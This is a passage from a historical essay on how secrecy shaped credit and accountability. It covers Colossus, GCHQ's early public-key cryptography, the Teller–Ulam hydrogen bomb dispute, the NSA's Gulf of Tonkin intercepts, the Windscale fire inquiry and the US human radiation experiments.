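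Haigh and Priestley conclude that Colossus was not programmable, because its users could not change the order of its operations. They could use plugs and switches to choose which signals to combine and what combination would add one to a counter, but Colossus always read the tape to the end, printed any count above a set threshold, moved a wheel on and started again. Haigh and Priestley compare this to a washing machine, whose owner can select a cycle or skip a rinse but cannot invent a new sequence. ENIAC's users, by contrast, had to work out a new sequence for every problem. The two historians had repeated the usual description of Colossus as programmable in an earlier book. They discovered the mistake while preparing their technical manual, *Colossus*, with the help of the *General Report*'s instructions for operating the controls.

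Randell had already defended a broader meaning of the term in a 2015 email exchange with Haigh, *What does "programmable" mean?* He pointed out that the codebreakers also used Colossus to find wheel patterns, a very different task from the one its designers had in mind, and suggested distinguishing practical from theoretical programmability. People who used the machine gave mixed descriptions of it. Howard Campaigne, an American naval officer who worked with it at Bletchley, wrote in his foreword to Flowers's memoir that it was "programmable by means of a switchboard" but not sequence controlled. Flowers thought its features "may justify its being regarded as the first digital computer". Elsewhere he preferred to call it a processor, and said it resembled a modern computer about as much as Stephenson's *Rocket* resembled the last steam locomotives.

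Even on a generous definition, it is doubtful that Colossus was the first electronic computer. The Atanasoff-Berry Computer, an American machine that solved sets of linear equations electronically, was slightly earlier. Colossus was first only if it counts as programmable and the American machine does not. That requires a definition of "programmable" loose enough to include plugs and switches that did not change the sequence of operations.

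Newman was the man best placed to turn the Colossi into computers, since he knew exactly what they could do and was about to lead a computing group at Manchester, but he wanted them mainly for parts. Copeland wrote that the machines were "smashed to pieces" and that, had they survived for scientific use, the internet might have arrived a decade or more earlier. In June 1945 Newman advised keeping two complete machines for further investigation and salvaging the counters and tape readers from the others for new computer projects. The remaining racks, including the circuits that imitated the German wheels, could go back to Dollis Hill for scrap. He expected the slower Robinsons to be more useful for new problems because they could compare any two tapes. Travis followed his advice, and most of the Colossi did disappear.

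The label owes a good deal to the timing and terms of the release. Colossus became public just as the history of computing was becoming a field, and its historians were preoccupied with which machine came first. Lawyers had spent years taking testimony from the inventors of rival American machines, while the British designers had to stay silent. In an October 2025 mailing-list exchange, *Tommy Flowers*, Haigh wrote that joining the argument over the first computer was the obvious and only way to show that Colossus mattered historically. Officials had also forbidden Randell to say outright that Colossus was a codebreaking machine, so he had little to offer his audience except its place in the history of computers. Because the technical papers were still closed, nobody could test the comparison with ENIAC in detail.

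American secrecy also affected how Colossus was compared with other machines. Randell stated that no American codebreaking machine of the time matched Colossus in size or complexity, and in 1976 he had no means of knowing otherwise. Files released later describe several ambitious electronic machines. The US Army's Superscritcher, built to attack Enigma, had more than 3,500 valves, over twice as many as the first Colossus, but came too late to be of use. Another machine, the Freak, used electronic counters and paper tape, as Colossus did. Its builders began it earlier than Colossus, in mid-1942, and abandoned it two years later because it never worked reliably. Haigh and Priestley conclude that Colossus was by far the most useful of these machines, though not the most technologically ambitious.

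The Society for the History of Technology (2019) praised their research on the label in a prize citation, but museums, magazines and the public mostly still use the label as they did before.

### The famous forgotten engineer

Secrecy deprived Flowers of recognition. Until the 1970s he could not tell anyone what he had built, and he had retired by the time he could. Randell helped to arrange an honorary doctorate for him from Newcastle in 1977, and *The Times* reported it prominently. A BBC documentary in 2011 presented him and Tutte as Bletchley's "lost heroes". Crypto Museum records that BT, the successor to his old employer, unveiled a life-size bronze bust of him in 2013. English Heritage's *FLOWERS, Tommy (1905–1998)* describes the blue plaque that went up at Dollis Hill in 2023. Neill (2023) wrote in *Tommy Flowers* that Flowers's name "often goes unnoticed".

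The historian James Sumner, writing in the *Tommy Flowers* exchange, observed that publicity for a forgotten hero often makes people more convinced that he is forgotten. He was prompted by a *Guardian* article that had just introduced Flowers as the working-class hero missing from the films. Sumner thought most of the article was careful about the scale of the project, and suggested that writers more or less have to open with a "forgotten hero" before they can get to the detail. Turing's supporters were still calling him forgotten in 2012, when he was already among the most famous scientists in history, and stopped only after *The Imitation Game* came out two years later.

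Secrecy gave rise to this story, which was true for thirty years, but the story has lasted for other reasons. Histories of Bletchley began with Enigma, which became public well before Tunny, and *The Imitation Game* mentions neither Tunny nor Colossus. Haigh adds that people remember individual ideas more readily than large engineering systems, which take a team to build. A man from a poor family who earned his degree at night school and defied the experts also makes an excellent subject. That version needs the experts to have tried to stop him, so writers have a reason to keep the story of Bletchley's refusal even though Newman's letters are now open.

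Flowers's disappointment probably coloured the story as well. After the war his group had a contract to build Turing's ACE computer but backed out to work on telephone exchanges, which interested him far more. This undercuts the frequent suggestion in retellings that secrecy kept him from a career in computers. He later quarrelled with the telephone industry because he refused to use computers to control exchanges when his colleagues thought he should. Haigh thinks that bitterness about this quarrel led Flowers to describe the war in interviews as a time of blanket resistance to electronics.

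Replacing Turing with Flowers as the lone genius repeats the mistake of crediting one person. Broadhurst, who had joined the Post Office as a labourer, helped to design the first Colossus but is much less well known. Wynn-Williams supplied Heath Robinson's counters, and Newman's section worked out how to use the machines. Haigh and Priestley's account mentions but does not name the women who did some of the wiring at Dollis Hill and in the Post Office's Birmingham factory.

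## Sealed papers and disputes over who invented what

Flowers lost recognition for Colossus partly because he had to keep quiet about it while other engineers built electronic computers openly. A scientist who publishes first can usually expect priority, credit and influence on later work. In cases like his, a secret inventor may have priority for decades without credit or influence, while someone who makes the same discovery later and publishes it becomes famous and changes the field.

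### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

People who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to share a secret key beforehand, and armed forces spent heavily on delivering keys safely. Public-key cryptography removes this need. The recipient makes a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the recipient can decrypt it, using the private key. Online shops and banks now depend on this method.

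In 1969, the British military asked James Ellis, a cryptographer at GCHQ, to look into the problem of distributing keys, according to *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (Singh, 1999). Ellis came across a wartime Bell Telephone report that suggested protecting a phone call by having the listener add noise to the line and then subtract it, so that an eavesdropper would hear only the noise. The two speakers needed no shared key because the recipient took part in the encryption.

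In January 1970 Ellis proved that written messages could work the same way. His internal history of 1987, *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, explains the proof using three imaginary look-up tables. The recipient picks a secret random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result to the sender. The sender looks up that result together with the message in the second table and sends back the entry. The recipient then uses the secret number to recover the message from the third table. If the tables are large and random enough, an eavesdropper with copies of all three still cannot work backwards. Tables that large would be impossible to build, so Ellis had shown only that a method could exist.

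Clifford Cocks, a new recruit to GCHQ trained in number theory, found a practical method of public-key encryption in about half an hour in 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers and publishes their product, N. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power N, divides the result by N and sends the remainder. If the primes are 5 and 7, N is 35 and the message 2 becomes 18. Reversing the calculation is easy for someone who knows the primes, but nobody has published a quick way to recover them from N when they are very large.

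Malcolm Williamson, a school friend of Cocks who had also joined GCHQ, thought Cocks's method was too good to be true and spent five hours looking for a flaw. He came up with another method, in which two sides pass a message back and forth and each applies and then removes its own secret power. Later he found a simpler version. Each side raises an agreed number to a secret power, divides by another agreed number and sends the remainder. Each then repeats the calculation on the number it receives, using its own secret power, and both get the same result, which they can use as a key.

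American academics reached the same ideas without knowing of the British work. Most of the dates below come from Ellis's list of references.

| Idea | GCHQ paper | Open publication |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared key | Ellis, January 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, June 1976 |
| Method based on factoring, now called RSA | Cocks, 20 November 1973 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 4 April 1977 |
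| Methods based on secret powers | Williamson, 21 January 1974; simpler version, 10 August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 (simpler version) |
| Method based on the "knapsack" puzzle | None | Ralph Merkle and Hellman, October 1977 |

GCHQ was years ahead on the general idea of public-key encryption and on the method based on factoring. Its lead on key exchange is less certain, because the method now named after Diffie and Hellman is Williamson's simpler version, which he did not write up until August 1976, the month they were writing their own paper. GCHQ had seen their earlier paper by then, since Ellis commented on it in a classified paper in July, according to Bomgardner's NSA history article *Non-Secret Encryption*. Ellis maintained that Williamson had thought of the simpler scheme long before writing it down. Singh says Williamson discovered it at home early in 1974, but Singh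 may have confused it with the earlier scheme.

Even inside GCHQ, colleagues often credited Ellis with Williamson's simpler method, presumably because Ellis had described it to them. He corrected this in his history.

GCHQ did not use Cocks's method. Cocks says in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that his employers considered it seriously but decided, correctly at the time, that it was too expensive. When Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent, Williamson wanted GCHQ to block it by making its own work public, but his managers refused. GCHQ considered announcing the work in 1984 but dropped the plan during the row over *Spycatcher*, a retired intelligence officer's memoirs.

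Cocks was due to speak about RSA at a conference on 18 December 1997. If someone in the audience had asked whether he had invented it, GCHQ's rules would have required him to lie, so managers finally let him open his talk with a short history of the British work. GCHQ also put on its website the account by Ellis, who had died on 25 November.

### What the open inventors added

Diffie and Hellman also invented digital signatures, which let a recipient check that a message came from a particular sender. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) says that GCHQ had not thought of them. Schneier attributes this to military life, where units trust their superiors and have little need to deal with strangers. He accepts that the British found the mathematics first but thinks they never understood its significance. He also says they did not see it as a solution to the problem of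 managing keys, but this goes too far, because Ellis had started from that problem.

The published work also had more influence on governments. Campbell (1999), in *Going to war over prime numbers*, reports that a leading American designer of equipment for verifying arms control treaties learned of digital signatures from *Scientific American* and started work immediately. By 1986 the RSA method was running in monitoring boxes around a Soviet nuclear test site. GCHQ's security branch later sold an email encryption system based on public keys, but Campbell says the system owed nothing to the branch's own early discoveries.

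Diffie accepted that the British had made the discovery in parallel, though he thought GCHQ had never realised how important it was. Hellman sympathised with the secret inventors, but told Wayner (1997), in *British Document Outlines Early Encryption Discovery*, "that's the agreement they made when they agreed to work in secret". He also pointed out that government cryptographers could read decades of classified research, while he and his colleagues had been "working in a vacuum". Williamson, by contrast, could not ask anyone outside for help, though he wrote in one of his papers that he needed it from someone who knew more number theory.

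### Teller and Ulam

Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam both claimed credit for the hydrogen bomb, and because they belonged to the same secret project, no outside publication could settle the dispute. In early 1951, at Los Alamos, they found the idea that made the weapon feasible, and that March they described it in a joint report. The physicist Kenneth Ford, who worked on the project as a graduate student, calls the released copy "mostly white space" in the National Security Archive's *New Memoir by Participant in U.S. H-Bomb Program Sheds Light* (2015). Outsiders have had to rely on what the two men and their colleagues said later.

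Teller at first shared the credit. His 1955 article in *Science*, "The Work of Many People", named 58 men and came as close as security allowed to describing what each had done, according to Time's *The Work of Many Men*. But in a 1962 book he claimed sole responsibility for the central idea. Ulam protested in a letter to Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that he was not getting credit for what he called "my little role". The letter was classified secret, so readers of Teller's book could not see Ulam's objection.

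In 1979, ill and unsure whether he would live, Teller recorded a statement that gave Ulam no credit for the invention. In his 2001 memoirs, he called Ulam's suggestion "far from original". Ulam's 1976 autobiography was balanced, but Chadwick (2026) relates in *The spark of the Super* that Ulam in later life told stories over lunch at the laboratory that made Teller's part sound minimal. Teller conceded in his memoirs that memories "delete some events and magnify others". Dyson (2007), in *Edward Teller*, quotes this passage against hostile reviewers who had pointed out inaccuracies.

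Ulam and Teller also gave conflicting dates. Ulam wrote in 1962 that he had the idea early in January 1951, but Ford thinks it was almost surely in February. Teller said in 1979 that he had known how to solve the problem before 15 January, probably in December 1950. The joint report doesn't resolve the conflict, since it shows only that both men had put their names to the idea by March.

Chadwick, a senior manager at Los Alamos, divides the breakthrough into two parts. The first is Ulam's proposal and Teller's addition to it, which went into the joint report. The second is the theory Teller developed soon afterwards with Frederic de Hoffmann. Anyone who counts both will tend to give Teller more of the credit. Hans Bethe, a consultant to the project, and Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, gave Teller the larger share. Two of Teller's former doctoral students gave him all the credit,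 while another colleague, Bengt Carlson, gave it all to Ulam.

Chadwick turned these opinions into percentages of credit, which averaged 64 for Teller and 36 for Ulam. The average depends on whose views happened to survive, and he admits in a footnote that no professional historian would be foolish enough to attempt such a calculation. His longer article, *The Teller–Ulam Innovation at 75*, relies on many sources that are not widely available. He also wants to credit de Hoffmann, Enrico Fermi and Emil Konopinski, whose earlier laboratory paper contains some of the same ideas.

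Releasing the whole report would help outsiders judge how much of it was new, but would probably not end the quarrel, because the colleagues who disagreed had worked on the bomb themselves. A patent might have recorded who invented what, but Teller refused to co-sign it. He also disliked being called the father of the hydrogen bomb. Bernstein (2007), in *Of Martians, aerodynamics, and fathering the bomb*, suggests that this seemingly modest quibble let Teller accept the honour without sharing it with Ulam, though Bernstein calls the idea speculative.

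Richard Garwin, a young physicist, had a central part in designing the device that the United States tested in November 1952. He greatly influenced the weapon, whoever had the original idea, yet the public heard little of his part for half a century. The New York Times' *A Scientist Fighting Nuclear Armageddon Hid a 50-Year Secret* (2025) says it was obscured even from his family. Teller credited Garwin with the design in a 1979 statement, as he was willing to praise a colleague when the praise did not threaten his own claim to the idea. The newspaper obtained a transcript of the statement shortly before Garwin discussed it in NPR's *H - Bomb* (2001).

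### Should credit go to whoever publishes?

Some cryptographers think secret inventors have little claim to credit at all. Ray Dillinger and Jon Callas made the case in a mailing-list exchange, *40 years of "Diffie-Hellman"* (2016). Their argument has four steps:

1. Credit is a reward for giving the world something useful.
2. An invention that nobody publishes does the world no good.
3. Diffie and Hellman gave the world public-key cryptography, and did not steal it from anyone.
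4. Credit for it therefore belongs to them.

The academics do not appear to have stolen the idea from the British. Singh calls their discovery wholly independent, and Diffie seems to have heard rumours of the British work only in the early 1980s, after he had published. Independence is often harder to establish, as in the 2026 dispute over credit for solving the Navier–Stokes problem.

An invention can be useful without being published. Colossus helped the Allies for more than a year while hardly anyone knew it existed. GCHQ's encryption work came much closer to being useless, because GCHQ did not use Cocks's method or tell the people who could have.

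Another participant in the exchange replied that Ellis, Cocks and Williamson deserved more credit as individuals because their employer had prevented them from publishing. This is a fair answer to anyone who blames them for their silence. Hellman's point that they had agreed to it has some force, but Cocks had been at GCHQ for only a few weeks and could hardly have known what he was giving up, and Williamson had asked to go public. Still, the reply does not show that the three men benefited anyone. It holds only if people can also earn credit for solving a hard problem, whatever happens to the solution, and the starting assumption rules that out.

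Most people seem to believe this, or Flowers's story would not have moved them. On this view, GCHQ's employees can have credit for their mathematics, GCHQ takes the blame for the benefit lost when it decided to keep quiet, and Diffie and Hellman keep the credit for changing the world's communications. Hellman took a similar view when he first heard about the British work. According to Singh, he thought each side's discoveries should be a footnote in the history of the other's.

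A rule that credits whoever publishes first cannot settle the hydrogen bomb dispute, because neither Edward Teller nor Stanislaw Ulam could publish the idea. It would favour whichever of them first gave the public his own version.

### Proving a claim after decades

GCHQ released retyped versions of its papers on the web and at first would not supply the originals. Campbell reports that Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, called this "thoroughly unsatisfactory" because somebody could have improved the wording or the dates. In March 2016 GCHQ published two of Ellis's 1970 papers, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography*. The scan of his original proof differs from the web version only in layout and small copying errors. This removes much of the suspicion, although the scan also came from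 GCHQ, which is the organisation making the claim.

Papers in another agency's files are better evidence than GCHQ's own. On 15 October 1976 Andrew Arenth of the NSA wrote a memorandum assessing the damage done by Diffie and Hellman's work, and he cited Williamson's top-secret paper of 1974. He was writing for colleagues, 21 years before GCHQ claimed anything in public, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate a British achievement. A secret NSA review of 1986 cites all three GCHQ men, according to Burksblog's *NSA Critiques Public Key Cryptography* (2013). The NSA is not a neutral source, because it is a close ally of GCHQ, but a forger would have had to tamper with both agencies' files.

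Arenth's memorandum also indirectly supports Cocks's claim. Williamson said that he found his own method while looking for a flaw in Cocks's, so if Williamson's paper dates from 1974, Cocks's work must be at least as old. This inference depends on testimony, but Cocks and Williamson gave Singh consistent accounts.

The papers contain admissions that a forger would probably have left out. Williamson wrote that he had "come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption", and Ellis conceded that nobody at GCHQ had anticipated the knapsack method.

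Witnesses can disagree even about a single conversation. Diffie visited Ellis in Cheltenham in September 1982, hoping to confirm the rumours, and they went to a pub. Diffie later recalled Ellis telling him, "You did much more with this than we did." He told Wayner that Ellis said this within an hour of their meeting, whereas Singh puts a similar remark at the end of the visit. In a classified memorandum that month, Ellis reported that Diffie had suddenly asked him how he came to invent the method, and that he had replied "that is what you did. Who said I did?"

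Ellis's memorandum is the record of the meeting made at the time, but he had consulted GCHQ and the NSA about the meeting beforehand and would have been in trouble if he had admitted anything. Diffie had drunk three pints of strong cider, and Ellis had to walk him around the town until he was sober.

The NSA has a weaker claim of its own. Its former director, Bobby Inman, said the agency had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s, but Campbell found that nobody had ever substantiated this. When David Kahn asked the NSA to declassify documents so he could write the history properly, a staff member told him that the people who had done the work did not want to be interviewed.

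## Errors recorded by internal historians and official inquiries

Secret organisations investigate their own mistakes, sometimes through an inquiry within weeks and sometimes through a staff historian decades later. These investigators can read papers closed to outsiders, but the organisation or its government decides who may read their findings. A few people with security clearance can therefore know what went wrong while others are still debating it.

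### The attack that did not happen

In August 1964 President Lyndon Johnson responded to a reported attack on two destroyers, which had not in fact happened, by ordering the first American air raids on North Vietnam, and Congress authorised him to use force there more or less as he saw fit. One of the destroyers, the *Maddox*, had been collecting radio and radar signals in the Gulf of Tonkin, close to where South Vietnamese crews in an American-backed programme were raiding the coast. North Vietnamese torpedo boats did attack her on the afternoon of 2 August. On the night of 4 August, in rain squalls and high waves, she and the *Turner Joy* reported more than twenty torpedoes and fired about 370 shells at radar contacts. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that James Stockdale, a navy pilot who flew low around the ships for over ninety minutes, saw no boats. Captain John Herrick, who commanded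 the patrol, reported that freak weather and "overeager sonarmen" might explain many of the contacts, though in his next message he said he was certain that the original ambush had been real.

Intercepted messages convinced officials in Washington that the attack had happened, but American listeners had misread them. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), reviewed the errors again in his reply to a critic, *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (Hanyok, 2006). Before the supposed battle, a Marine listening post at Phu Bai in South Vietnam interpreted one message as an order for three boats to prepare for operations that night, and it warned the destroyers. A navy station in the Philippines translated the same message as instructions for refuelling two of the boats. About three and a half hours after its warning, Phu Bai reported that the boats had engine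 trouble and were being towed to another port. NSA analysts then suggested, without any intercept to support it, that other craft from a base some seventy miles away had carried out the attack.

The most influential mistake concerned a North Vietnamese report of losses. The station in the Philippines translated it as "we sacrificed two comrades", but NSA headquarters issued a version in which the Vietnamese had sacrificed two boats. The Vietnamese words for "comrade" and "boat", *dong chi* and *tau*, are nothing alike. The message almost certainly described the real fight of 2 August.

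At about four that afternoon in Washington, Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, and Admiral Sharp, the Pacific commander, were discussing whether there had been an attack at all. They agreed to hold the air strike until Sharp had a definite report. About ninety minutes later, Sharp called to say he was satisfied, because he had now seen the version that mentioned the boats, and McNamara let the strike go ahead.

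### Three internal histories

The NSA's own writers reached very different conclusions about these messages. An early account for the agency's staff said that inside the NSA "the picture was far from hazy" and called the intercepts persuasive. A top-secret history of 1995, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, concluded that the White House had gone to war on information that was probably invalid, and recorded that the NSA analyst who studied the traffic had thought the whole thing a mistake. It credited the agency with never having confirmed the attack of 4 August, but Hanyok later quoted an NSA summary of 6 August 1964 that offered "further confirmation" of North Vietnamese involvement that night.

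Hanyok's study, "Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish", appeared in the NSA's classified journal, *Cryptologic Quarterly*, in early 2001. His conclusion that no second attack took place would not have surprised many outsiders. The journalist I. F. Stone had questioned the attack within weeks, and a Senate committee had cast serious doubt on it in 1968. Hanyok's new finding was that NSA officers had mishandled the evidence. A *New York Times* report excerpted in History News Network's *Vietnam Study by NSC Historian, Casting Doubts on Tonkin Gulf, Remains Secret* lists uncorrected translations, altered intercept times and selective quotation. Hanyok blamed mid-level officers. He thought they were covering up their earlier errors and had no political motive, and he did not think that Johnson or the heads of the agency knew.

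According to the Naval Institute's article, almost 90 per cent of the intercepts that would have given a conflicting account never reached the Pentagon or the White House. Hanyok wrote in 2006 that much of the material gave no evidence either way, so a good part of what the agency left out contained no direct contradiction. The lack of radio traffic was still significant, because American stations had heard the boats talking to each other and to their headquarters on 2 August but picked up nothing of the kind on 4 August.

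The same article accuses McNamara of deliberately distorting the evidence. Its strongest support is that at a press conference on 6 August he denied knowing about the South Vietnamese raids, although he had already told the President that they had a bearing on the first attack. That was a lie, but it did not concern the intercepts, about which both Hanyok and the 1995 history treat the politicians as misinformed.

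### Why the study took almost five years to come out

From 2002 Hanyok and other government historians argued for publishing the study, but senior officials at the agency refused. An intelligence official told the *New York Times* that by 2003 the policymakers feared comparisons with the faulty intelligence used to justify the invasion of Iraq. Matthew Aid, an independent researcher writing a history of the agency, heard about the findings and requested the study under the Freedom of Information Act. The National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005) dates his request to April 2004, but the *Times* dated it to 2003. When Aid learned that officials were blocking the release, he went to the *Times*, which ran the story on 31 October 2005. The agency put the study online overnight on 30 November, with more than 140 other documents.

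The agency denied any political motive. Its spokesman, Don Weber, attributed the delay to a "preferred practice of providing the public a more contextual perspective", which meant declassifying the intercepts and other papers that Hanyok had used (Shrader 2005, *Classified article in journal raises questions on Vietnam War*). He later said that there had never been a decision to withhold the study (report carried by History News Network, *Robert J. Hanyok*). The agency did release the papers, which were far more useful to historians than the study would have been alone, and preparing them must have taken time. But Weber's explanation does not account for the refusals that began in 2002, though the evidence for the Iraq motive comes from an unnamed official.

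### Giles against Hanyok

Louis Giles, the NSA's director of policy and records, wrote a rebuttal, *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), within days of the release. He accepted that there had been no second attack and that the report of losses actually described the events of 2 August. He denied that anyone had skewed or withheld intelligence, and thought the agency had "performed magnificently". Hanyok's reply addressed seven points, four of which matter most.

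Giles argued that the intercepts had not been decisive, and quoted McNamara as telling the Senate in 1968 that they were "not the deciding factor". Hanyok checked the transcript and found that Senator Symington had spoken those words and McNamara had merely agreed. The correction weakens Giles's argument less than it appears to, since McNamara had also just said that he would have reached the same conclusions without the intercepts. Hanyok's stronger evidence is that the strike was on hold until Sharp saw the mistranslation.

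Giles also pointed out that Johnson knew of the doubt over "comrades" and "boats", which hardly suggests concealment. Johnson recalled in his memoirs that experts had told him the phrase could mean either. Hanyok replied that the phrase was not ambiguous, and that the experts could have settled the question by looking at the Vietnamese text.

That text has disappeared from the agency's archive. Giles suggested that staff had routinely destroyed it, as the rules allowed for raw intercepts, or had passed it to the Defense Intelligence Agency. Hanyok showed that the missing items were a finished, numbered translation and the technical supplements sent with two field reports, not raw intercepts. The agency had kept other documents of the same type. As late as December 1967, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that the original traffic was in an NSA store in Maryland.

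Finally, the two men disagreed about an NSA chronology of October 1964 that presented the second attack as real. Giles had recently spoken to the manager who ordered it, and on that basis he called it a paper for internal historical use. Hanyok cited a memorandum of 31 August 1964 that proposed a joint post-mortem by the two intelligence agencies, due at about the time the chronology appeared. Giles gave no sources for most of what he wrote.

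Hanyok won most of these exchanges but did not prove intent. He admitted that he had no "smoking gun" and relied on a pattern of missing papers, changed translations and unsupported guesses, which he judged "most likely deliberate". Tired analysts who had few Vietnamese linguists and believed the navy's reports of a battle might have produced much of the same pattern. The missing translation would show whether the field station ever wrote "boats", but it would not explain why headquarters used the word.

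The agency published Giles's rebuttal on its website in May 2006. Hanyok's unclassified reply appeared in *Cryptologic Quarterly* that winter, but the agency did not approve it for public release until August 2015, in response to a records request, so for nine years outsiders could read the criticism but not the reply.

### The Windscale fire

An investigation into the error at Windscale began within a week of the fire there in October 1957. The two piles, on the coast of north-west England, were graphite reactors that made plutonium for British bombs. Air blew through them and up tall chimneys. Energy from radiation built up in the graphite, and the operators had to release it now and then by heating the pile, a procedure called a Wigner release. Pile No. 1 caught fire during one of these releases. Staff put the fire out with water on 11 October, at some risk of an explosion. By then the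 chimney had released about 1,800 terabecquerels of radioactive iodine, according to *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I*. The authorities banned milk from an area that grew to some 200 square miles.

Sir William Penney, who led the British weapons programme, chaired the inquiry. According to the abstract of a reprinted *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*, his committee sat at the site from 17 to 25 October, interviewed 37 people, examined 73 exhibits and reported on 26 October. The committee concluded that the operators had caused the fire by applying a second burst of nuclear heating "too soon and too rapidly" on 8 October. It praised how staff dealt with the fire once they found it, but was very critical of the equipment and the organisation.

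The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, wanted to publish Penney's report in full, but the Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, refused. Nuclear Engineering International's comparison of the two texts quotes his view that Penney had written with "scrupulous honesty, even ruthlessness", and says he feared for public confidence and for the nuclear agreement he was negotiating with the United States. Lorna Arnold, the Authority's official historian, later found Macmillan's copy. *No stranger to fall-out* (Barnaby, 1998) gives her recollection that a private secretary had attached a note saying the report was too technical for the Prime Minister to want to read, and that Macmillan had annotated every page in red.

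On 8 November 1957, Harold Macmillan told the Commons that he was anxious to give "the fullest possible information" (Hansard, 1957). He presented the Atomic Energy Office's White Paper, *Accident at Windscale No.1 Pile on 10th October, 1957* (1957), which contained a less technical version of the Penney committee's report, prepared by the committee itself. His introduction explained that the original dealt with a defence installation and assumed considerable technical knowledge, but did not mention the Americans.

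The published version summarised the findings faithfully, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It was detailed enough for Viscount Stonehaven to work out in the Lords which instruments the operators could have used during a Wigner release, and he praised it as an exemplary document with no attempt at "whitewashing" (Hansard, 1957). But Macmillan's introduction attributed the accident "partly to faults of judgment by the operating staff". He was passing on a memorandum from the Authority's chairman, who had blamed those faults on weak organisation. The press still looked for culprits, and in at least one case named a man who had been away throughout.

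When the archives opened the full report in January 1988, readers learned more about how dangerous the fire had been. Penney had recorded a glow at the back of the pile at 6.46 pm, yellow flames at 8 pm and blue ones half an hour later. The managers had feared that water might cause a hydrogen explosion or start a chain reaction, and that without it the whole pile might ignite. The committee had found no sign of the unauthorised experiments or secret weapon materials that many people suspected the government was hiding by suppressing the report. The Energy Secretary, Cecil Parkinson, told the Commons that the files contained nothing new on the causes or effects of the fire (Hansard, 1988). He had an interest in saying so, but he seems to have been more or less right about the causes.

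The full report did not clear the operators either, because Penney had also faulted the second heating. Arnold cleared them, using the wider files, in a book in which she described the fire as "an accident waiting to happen". David Mosey, who later studied reactor accidents, notes that the man in charge had fewer than a hundred words of written instructions for an operation known to be tricky. Arnold said that a well-known man, whom she would not name, pressed her to leave out the passage about unfairness to the staff. It was the only time anyone had asked her to remove something.

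She had also persuaded the government to open the Penney report and the other relevant papers together, so that people would not draw conclusions from incomplete evidence. Some records still stayed closed, and Margaret Thatcher declined to list them, in an answer printed in Hansard (1988). The catalogue entry for the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Release of 30 year old records about the Windscale fire in 1957* (2016) shows that the government file about the release was itself confidential until 2016.

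Penney had ten days to investigate, with some exhausted witnesses, and could not be sure what had caught fire. He thought it was probably a uranium fuel can, but could not rule out a cartridge of lithium and magnesium. Arnold thought the question might have to wait until somebody dismantled the pile. Penney's committee was not very independent, since he was the customer for Windscale's plutonium. When an MP asked for outside scientists, Macmillan replied that all the real experts worked for the Authority in one way or another. Outside assessors of AI companies would recognise this difficulty. The committee's reassurance about health has held up fairly well. According to the review *Airborne Radioiodine*, studies up to 2020 found no statistically significant rise in thyroid cancer among the people most exposed.

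### Secrecy to avoid lawsuits

Macmillan could say that Windscale was a defence plant. In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood of the US Atomic Energy Commission gave a more openly self-protective reason for secrecy. His memorandum to the commission's Oak Ridge office, itself secret until 1994, said that it should release no document about experiments on humans that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Staff were to classify such papers as secret.

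The experiments included injecting eighteen hospital patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947, to learn how quickly the body excreted it and so how to protect workers at the bomb plants. A congressional subcommittee described these injections in a 1986 report, *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs*, which attracted little attention. In November 1993 Eileen Welsome, a reporter on the *Albuquerque Tribune*, published the names and life stories of several of the patients, whom the scientific papers had identified only by code numbers. Hazel O'Leary, the Energy Secretary, said publicly that she was appalled, and in January 1994 President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments.

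The committee consisted of thirteen experts in fields such as medical ethics, radiation medicine, law and history, and one representative of the public. Its chair was Ruth Faden, a bioethicist at Johns Hopkins University. Clinton asked it to examine experiments between 1944 and 1974, as well as deliberate releases of radiation into the environment, and to decide which ethical standards to judge them by. The committee could ask for declassification but could not issue subpoenas. It depended on a presidential order telling federal agencies to search their files and hand over what they found. It also held public hearings around the country and interviewed doctors who had worked in the period.

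This design had an advantage over Penney's inquiry, because the committee did not belong to any of the agencies it was judging, and it published its evidence. The weakness was that agency staff did much of the searching, and members could ask for further searches only when they noticed a gap.

In its final report of October 1995, the US Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments counted nearly 4,000 federally sponsored experiments. Most had used small amounts of radioactive tracer that were unlikely to have hurt anyone. The committee found that, with one possible exception, nobody had told the patients injected with plutonium that they were in an experiment from which they could not expect to benefit. Officials had kept some of this work secret to avoid embarrassment and legal liability rather than to protect national security. The committee recommended an apology and compensation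 where such secrecy had prevented people from pursuing a grievance.

In the same month as Haywood's 1947 memorandum, the commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, wrote a letter setting conditions for human research. There had to be some hope of benefit to the patient, and two doctors had to certify in writing that the patient understood and agreed. The letter shows that people were already considering consent in 1947, so the secrecy cannot be excused on the grounds that the idea had not occurred to them. But the committee found little sign that Wilson's conditions had reached many of the researchers they were meant for.

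For most of the experiments, the committee could find only fragmentary records, often without the subjects' names or doses, so it could not determine how many people had been harmed. Clinton accepted the report and apologised on 3 October 1995, the day a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder, and the trial received most of the news coverage.

### A disaster reconstructed from fish and plants

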